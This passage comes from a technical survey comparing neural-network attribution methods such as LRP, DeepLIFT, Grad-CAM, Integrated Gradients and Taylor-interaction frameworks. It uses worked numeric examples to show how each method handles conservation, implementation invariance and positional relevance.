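This is some of the best evidence for LRP's transformer rules, because the comparison is with an actual intervention on the model. But it has little bearing on conservation. The formula multiplies ρ by a change in activation rather than the activation itself, so the estimates need not sum to any particular value. The rules seem to help because they leave out derivatives that are accurate only for tiny changes. An earlier analysis by Neel Nanda, a co-author of *RelP*, had blamed layer normalization for the failure of attribution patching in the residual stream.

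*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) also uses the rules without relying on conservation. It computes AttnLRP as the input times a modified gradient and applies it to time-series forecasting models to find which variables influence which. For each variable, it averages the absolute relevance over many examples, which discards the signs, so the averages no longer add up to the forecast.

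### Relevance for positions

A transformer also needs information about the order of its tokens. Many models get this from a positional encoding, a vector for each position that is added to the token's own vector. Ali and colleagues assign relevance to the sum of the two vectors, so a token's score includes its position's contribution. LRP-0 could separate the two. If the token contributes 3 to a neuron and its position contributes 1, the token receives three quarters of the neuron's relevance and the position receives one quarter. Dropping the position's quarter would break conservation, but adding it to the token's score would credit the token for its position.

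Other models, including Llama 2, rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Position then affects the output only through the attention weights. Ali and colleagues' rule treats these weights as constants, so it cannot give position any relevance, even when position affects the output. AttnLRP sends relevance to the queries and keys, but needs a further rule to divide it between content and position. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) addresses this problem and, in its subtitle, describes positional attribution as "the missing ingredient" for explaining transformers.

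## How the methods compare and what conservation leaves open

The last column of this table gives each method's scores on the running network at (2, 1), where the output is 5. For Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, x1 and x2 count as two positions of one feature map. "Kept" means an input that lowers a neuron's value gets a share of that neuron's relevance with the opposite sign.

| Method | What the scores add up to | Root or reference | Negative contributions | When it equals an LRP rule | x1, x2 |
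|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | output, counting biases | origin, in DTD's reading | kept | always | 6, 0 |
| Gradient × Input | output, counting biases, in a ReLU network | none | kept | LRP-0, if each linear piece of the activation function lies on a line through the origin | 6, 0 |
| DTD, z⁺-rule | output | one root per neuron | dropped | LRP-α1β0, if inputs are non-negative and no bias is positive | 3.5, 1.5 |
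| Excitation Backprop | 1 | none | dropped | z⁺-rule divided by the output, under the same conditions and with a positive output | 0.7, 0.3 |
| CAM | class score times the number of positions | none | kept | LRP-0 times the number of positions | – |
| Grad-CAM | class score in special cases | none | kept, until the final ReLU | LRP-0 before the final ReLU, if gradients are uniform over positions | 3, 1.5 |
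| HiResCAM | class score, counting biases, under the condition for LRP-0 | none | kept, until the ReLU for display | LRP-0, if all higher layers are linear, ReLU or max-pooling | 6, 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | output minus reference output | one reference input | kept | LRP-0 applied to differences; plain LRP-0 with a zero reference, no biases and activations that are zero at zero | 5.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | output minus reference output | one reference input | averaged over two orders | never in general, since it passes on two amounts per neuron | 4.5, 0.5 |
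| AttnLRP | output, counting biases and softmax constants | one per operation | kept | LRP-ε in linear layers, with new rules for attention | 6, 0 |

With a negligible ε, LRP-0, Gradient × Input, HiResCAM and AttnLRP are the same method on this network. CAM is the same as LRP-0 at the top of the networks that CAM requires. Excitation Backprop and the z⁺-rule form a second group.

Most of the conditions for equivalence concern the network rather than the method. If the bias is removed from the example network, the Rescale rule gives the same result as the first group, while the z⁺-rule assigns 4 to x1 and 2 to x2, and RevealCancel assigns 5 and 1. All of these methods then divide h2's relevance equally between the inputs, so they differ only in how they treat x2's negative contribution to h1.

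*Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly argues that none of a wider range of methods is free of assumptions. It cites Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### What conservation and positivity allow

For a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, conservation gives one equation with 50,176 unknown scores, and positivity only rules out solutions with negative scores. Montavon and colleagues gave two example heatmaps that satisfy both conditions, one that divides the relevance equally among the pixels and one that assigns it all to the first pixel.

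Requiring the rule to be local does not exclude these heatmaps either. In the running network, dividing each neuron's relevance equally between its inputs gives (2.5, 2.5), and assigning it all to the first input gives (5, 0). Both rules conserve relevance at every neuron, although neither uses the neuron's incoming weights or input activations.

A useless rule can also agree with a reasonable one on a particular input. DeepLIFT with the reference (1/3, 1/3) also gives (5, 0). The two rules differ at the input (0, 2), where the output is 3. The first-input rule gives all 3 to x1, although x1 is zero, while DeepLIFT gives −1/3 to x1 and 10/3 to x2.

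Sundararajan and colleagues call conservation of the difference from a baseline "completeness". They say that it implies another axiom, Sensitivity(a), which requires a feature to get a nonzero score if it is the only one that differs between the input and the baseline and the outputs differ. The first-input rule is a counterexample. Between (0, 0) and (0, 2), only x2 changes and the output rises from 0 to 3, but the rule gives x2 a score of zero. The implication holds only if unchanged features score zero, which is true of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT because each score contains the factor x_i − x̄_i.

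### Implementation invariance

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues propose that an attribution method should give such networks the same scores, a requirement they call implementation invariance. They argue that attribution assigns credit for the output to the inputs, so the network's internal details should not matter. Training from different random starting points can also produce different parameters for the same function, and they find it undesirable for the scores to change for that reason.

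The gradient passes automatically because it is a property of the function, and so do Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. LRP-0 also passes for ReLU networks, where it equals Gradient × Input. The z⁺-rule does not. At (2, 1) it gives (1, 0) for the unit max(0, x1 − x2). We can compute the same function in two steps:

u1 = x1 + x2,  u2 = 2·x2,  output = max(0, u1 − u2)

The output is still 1, and u1 receives all of it because u2 has a negative weight. But x1 contributes 2 to u1 and x2 contributes 1, so the scores become (2/3, 1/3).

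For DeepLIFT, Sundararajan and colleagues give this pair of networks:

F = max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2))

G = max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

F and G are equivalent because the expressions inside the outer max differ only when x1 is below 1, where both outputs are zero. At (3, 1) both output 1, but with the reference (0, 0), Rescale gives (1.5, −0.5) for F and (2, −1) for G.

| Method | max(0, x1 − x2) at (2, 1), directly | The same, through u1 and u2 | F at (3, 1) | G at (3, 1) |
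|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2, −1 | 2, −1 | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| z⁺ | 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.33 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Rescale | 2, −1 | 2, −1 | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| RevealCancel | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.33, −0.33 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2, −1 | 2, −1 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |

Each DeepLIFT rule passes the test that the other fails, so agreement on one pair of networks proves little. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives different scores for F and G. This is true if we leave the bias out of the denominator, in which case LRP produces the same two results as Rescale. If we include the bias, LRP-0 assigns the bias a score of −1 in both networks, and the inputs get the same scores in F as in G.

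They attribute the failure to the chain rule not holding for average slopes. Their formula does not show this, because the intermediate difference cancels and the two sides are equal. The problem arises when several paths meet. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the value inside G's outer max first falls to −1/3 and returns to zero only halfway, so the output is zero for the first half of the line. Rescale compares only the end points, where the value is 0 and 1, so it gets a slope of 1. In F the value rises steadily from −1 to 1, and Rescale correctly gets an average slope of 1/2.

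Even together, completeness and implementation invariance do not determine the scores. A path method adds up the gradient along a route from the reference to the input, and any route works if no feature reverses direction along it. Sundararajan and colleagues show that all path methods satisfy both axioms. In the running network with the reference (0, 0), raising x1 first gives the scores (5, 0), raising x2 first gives (4, 1), and the straight line of Integrated Gradients gives (5.5, −0.5).

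### Whether an explanation should depend on the computation

*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes the opposing view, that rule-based methods treat a network as neurons passing messages to one another, so their explanations depend on its structure by design. This dependence is reasonable to want when looking for the neurons behind a behaviour, as in relevance patching, because the scores then need to differ between two networks with different neurons.

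The argument is weaker when only the input scores matter. A person whose loan application was rejected wants to know which facts about them affected the decision, and the answer should not depend on whether the bank's software computes x1 − x2 in one step or two.

This dependence also affects one argument for DTD, which is that the z⁺-rule gives nearly even scores of (0.95, 1.05) for max(x1, x2) at (1.9, 2). For non-negative inputs, a network can also compute the maximum as x1 + max(0, x2 − x1). The z⁺-rule then gives (1.9, 0.1), so the larger input gets almost nothing. These scores also change smoothly with the inputs, but the nearly even split depended on the choice of network.

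*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tests attribution methods by giving the network VGG19 a grid of images and connecting each classification output to only one cell. Adding a linear layer that leaves the network's function unchanged shifts nearly all of the z⁺-rule's attribution to cells not connected to the output.

Two neurons that cancel each other are enough to produce this effect. Suppose a network computes max(0, x1 + 98·x2 − 98·x2), with a separate neuron for each of the three terms. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the output is 2 and x2 has no influence on it. The positive contributions are 2 and 98, so the z⁺-rule gives x2 98 percent of the relevance. Someone could add such neurons on purpose to hide a network's reliance on a feature, though the example does not show how often training produces them.

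*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* recommends canonization, which rewrites a network in a standard form before explaining it, usually by merging batch normalization into the neighbouring linear layer. Suppose a layer computes x2 − x1, which is −1 at (x1, x2) = (2, 1), and the normalization multiplies this by −1. Without merging, LRP-α1β0 passes the resulting relevance of 1 back to the layer and assigns all of it to x2, the only input with a positive contribution. After merging, the layer computes x1 − x2, so x1 receives all the relevance.

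Merging linear layers would also fix the example with u1 and u2, but it cannot turn G into F, because the ReLU inside G separates the two layers. Canonization therefore removes some arbitrary differences without making the rules invariant. AttnLRP's results also depend on how a program groups the products in attention, as You and colleagues found, and canonization cannot remove this dependence without a standard order of multiplication.

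*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) considers a stronger requirement, that two features with identical information should get equal scores. DeepLIFT does not meet it in general, because its multipliers depend on the weights. If x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, the models 3·x1 + x2 and 2·x1 + 2·x2 agree on that data, but at (1, 1) DeepLIFT gives (3, 1) for the first and (2, 2) for the second. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores. This is consistent with its implementation invariance, because the two models are different functions when x1 and x2 differ.

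### Taylor interaction effects

A rival approach to unifying the methods starts from the function's full Taylor expansion instead of a propagation rule. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) applied it to fourteen methods in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, and several of these researchers revised it in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*.

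The revised version expands the function at a baseline b and sorts the terms by the variables they contain. Terms with only one variable add up to that variable's independent effect, ψ(i). Terms with exactly the variables in a set S add up to their interaction effect, J(S). The output is then

f(x) = f(b) + Σ_i ψ(i) + Σ_S J(S)

In the paper's example, a classifier for study rooms computes 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. The 3 is an independent effect of the book, and the 2 is an interaction effect that appears only when all three objects are present.

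The effects can be found without calculating derivatives, because the paper proves that J(S) equals the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory. For two variables it is

J = f(x1, x2) − f(x1, b2) − f(b1, x2) + f(b1, b2)

In the running example network with a zero baseline, the output is 5 with both inputs, 5 with only x1 and 1 with only x2. The independent effects are 5 and 1, and the interaction effect is −1. Shapley values divide the interaction effect equally between the inputs and give (4.5, 0.5). Removing one input at a time assigns the full −1 to each input and gives (4, 0), which does not add up to the output of 5.

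The paper describes each method by the share of these effects it gives each input. An input's degree is its exponent in a Taylor term, so dividing a term in x1²·x2 by degree gives x1 two thirds of it. For every method except LRP-ε, the table describes one neuron at a time and groups the inputs by whether they raise or lower the neuron's value.

| Method | Input's own independent effect | Interactions that include the input | Effects that do not include it |
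|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε, with ReLU | first-order term only | none | none |
| LRP-αβ, raising inputs | α times all of it | α times a share, by degree among the raising inputs | α times a share of the effects among lowering inputs |
| LRP-αβ, lowering inputs | β times all of it | β times a share, by degree among the lowering inputs | β times a share of the effects among raising inputs |
| Deep Taylor | as LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0 | as LRP-αβ | as LRP-αβ |
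| DeepLIFT, Rescale | all of it | a share by degree | none |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | all of it | by degree within each group; each group gets half of a mixed interaction | none |

For h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) at (2, 1), the independent effects of x1 and x2 are 2 and 0, and their interaction effect is −1. Deep Taylor assigns the whole interaction to x1, giving scores of (1, 0). RevealCancel divides it equally, giving (1.5, −0.5). Rescale gives (2, −1), which is equivalent to assigning it all to x2. All three methods conserve the neuron's output of 1, which here requires distributing the −1 between the inputs, and they differ only in how they distribute it.

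### The three principles

The revised framework judges the methods by three principles:

1. Low approximation error: the terms that a method uses should account for nearly all of the output.
2. No unrelated allocation: an effect should go only to the variables that produce it.
3. Complete allocation: the shares of each effect should add up to that effect.

According to the paper, both DeepLIFT rules satisfy all three, as do DeepSHAP, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over baselines. LRP-ε, Gradient × Input and Grad-CAM fail the first because they use only first-order terms. LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor fail the second because inputs that raise the output are credited with effects produced entirely by inputs that lower it. Removing one input at a time fails the third.

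The third principle is close to conservation, and the second excludes an equal division among all pixels. But the principles do not determine how an interaction should be divided among its variables. For a term with x1²·x2·x3², Integrated Gradients gives the variables 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, while Shapley values give each a third, and both satisfy all three principles. The 2021 version used a different third principle, an unbiased choice of baseline. According to the paper, meeting the principles does not make a method ideal.

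### Testing the framework's assumptions

A ReLU network has no Taylor series at its kinks, so both versions of the framework replace ReLU with softplus, which affects the verdict on Deep Taylor. With a zero baseline and a bias of at most zero, as DTD requires, a ReLU unit is off at the baseline and stays off if we add only inputs that lower it. The effects among those inputs are therefore exactly zero, so there are none for Deep Taylor to misallocate. With softplus, x2's independent effect on h1 is −0.38 instead of 0, and Deep Taylor assigns that effect to x1.

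The verdict is still right for some complete networks. If we put an outer max around the earlier network max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x2), the z⁺-rule satisfies the second principle at every unit. But it still gives the dummy feature x2 a third of the relevance at (2, 1), so it violates the principle for the network as a whole.

DeepLIFT has the same problem. The network x1 + F − G outputs x1 for every input because F and G cancel. At (3, 1), with a zero reference, Rescale gives x1 a score of 3 + 1.5 − 2 = 2.5 and x2 a score of −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. The scores correctly add up to 3, but x2 should score 0. The paper analyses Rescale only one layer at a time, so its statement that DeepLIFT satisfies all three principles does not carry over to deep networks.

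A different weakness is that the paper expands most methods at the baseline but takes the gradient for LRP-ε and Gradient × Input at the actual input. The gradients at these two points can be very different. For y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) at (1, 1), the first-order terms are 1 and 1 using the gradient at the origin, but 0 and 0 using the one at the input. The approximation error also depends on the network. A ReLU network without biases has none, because its Gradient × Input scores add up exactly to the output.

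The general formula lets each method use any weights, so it is easy to satisfy. In the running network, the equal division (2.5, 2.5) fits if x1 receives 2.5 times the interaction effect of −1 and x2 receives −1.5 times that effect. These weights add up to 1, as complete allocation requires. Integrated Gradients needs weights of −0.5 and 1.5 here. As with the claim that LRP covers other methods, writing a method in the common form reveals little about it unless the form restricts the weights in advance.

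The experiments compare the formulas with the actual scores for seven methods, but do not test the results for LRP, Deep Taylor or DeepLIFT. The errors are at most 0.16 percent on polynomials and 2.69 percent on a small sigmoid network. These tests use only first- and second-order terms, and create the baseline by adding random noise to the input. If the noise is small, a second-order expansion will be accurate for almost any smooth network. In further tests, methods that satisfied all three principles were usually better at predicting the effect of changing the input, and were slightly better at locating objects.

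### Attributing the attributions

More recent work reports interactions between features separately instead of folding them into one score per feature. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) treats each attribution score as a function of the input and applies the attribution method to it again. For f = 3·x1·x2 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1.5. A second application splits each 1.5 into 0.75 from x1 and 0.75 from x2.

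*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) shows that such second-level scores add up to the first-level ones, for both repeated Integrated Gradients and repeated Shapley values. It also considers the Shapley-Taylor interaction index, which here assigns the whole output of 3 to the pair and nothing to either feature alone. Both ways of dividing the output conserve it, but the second-level scores credit x1 alone with 0.75, even though the product is zero whenever x2 is zero.
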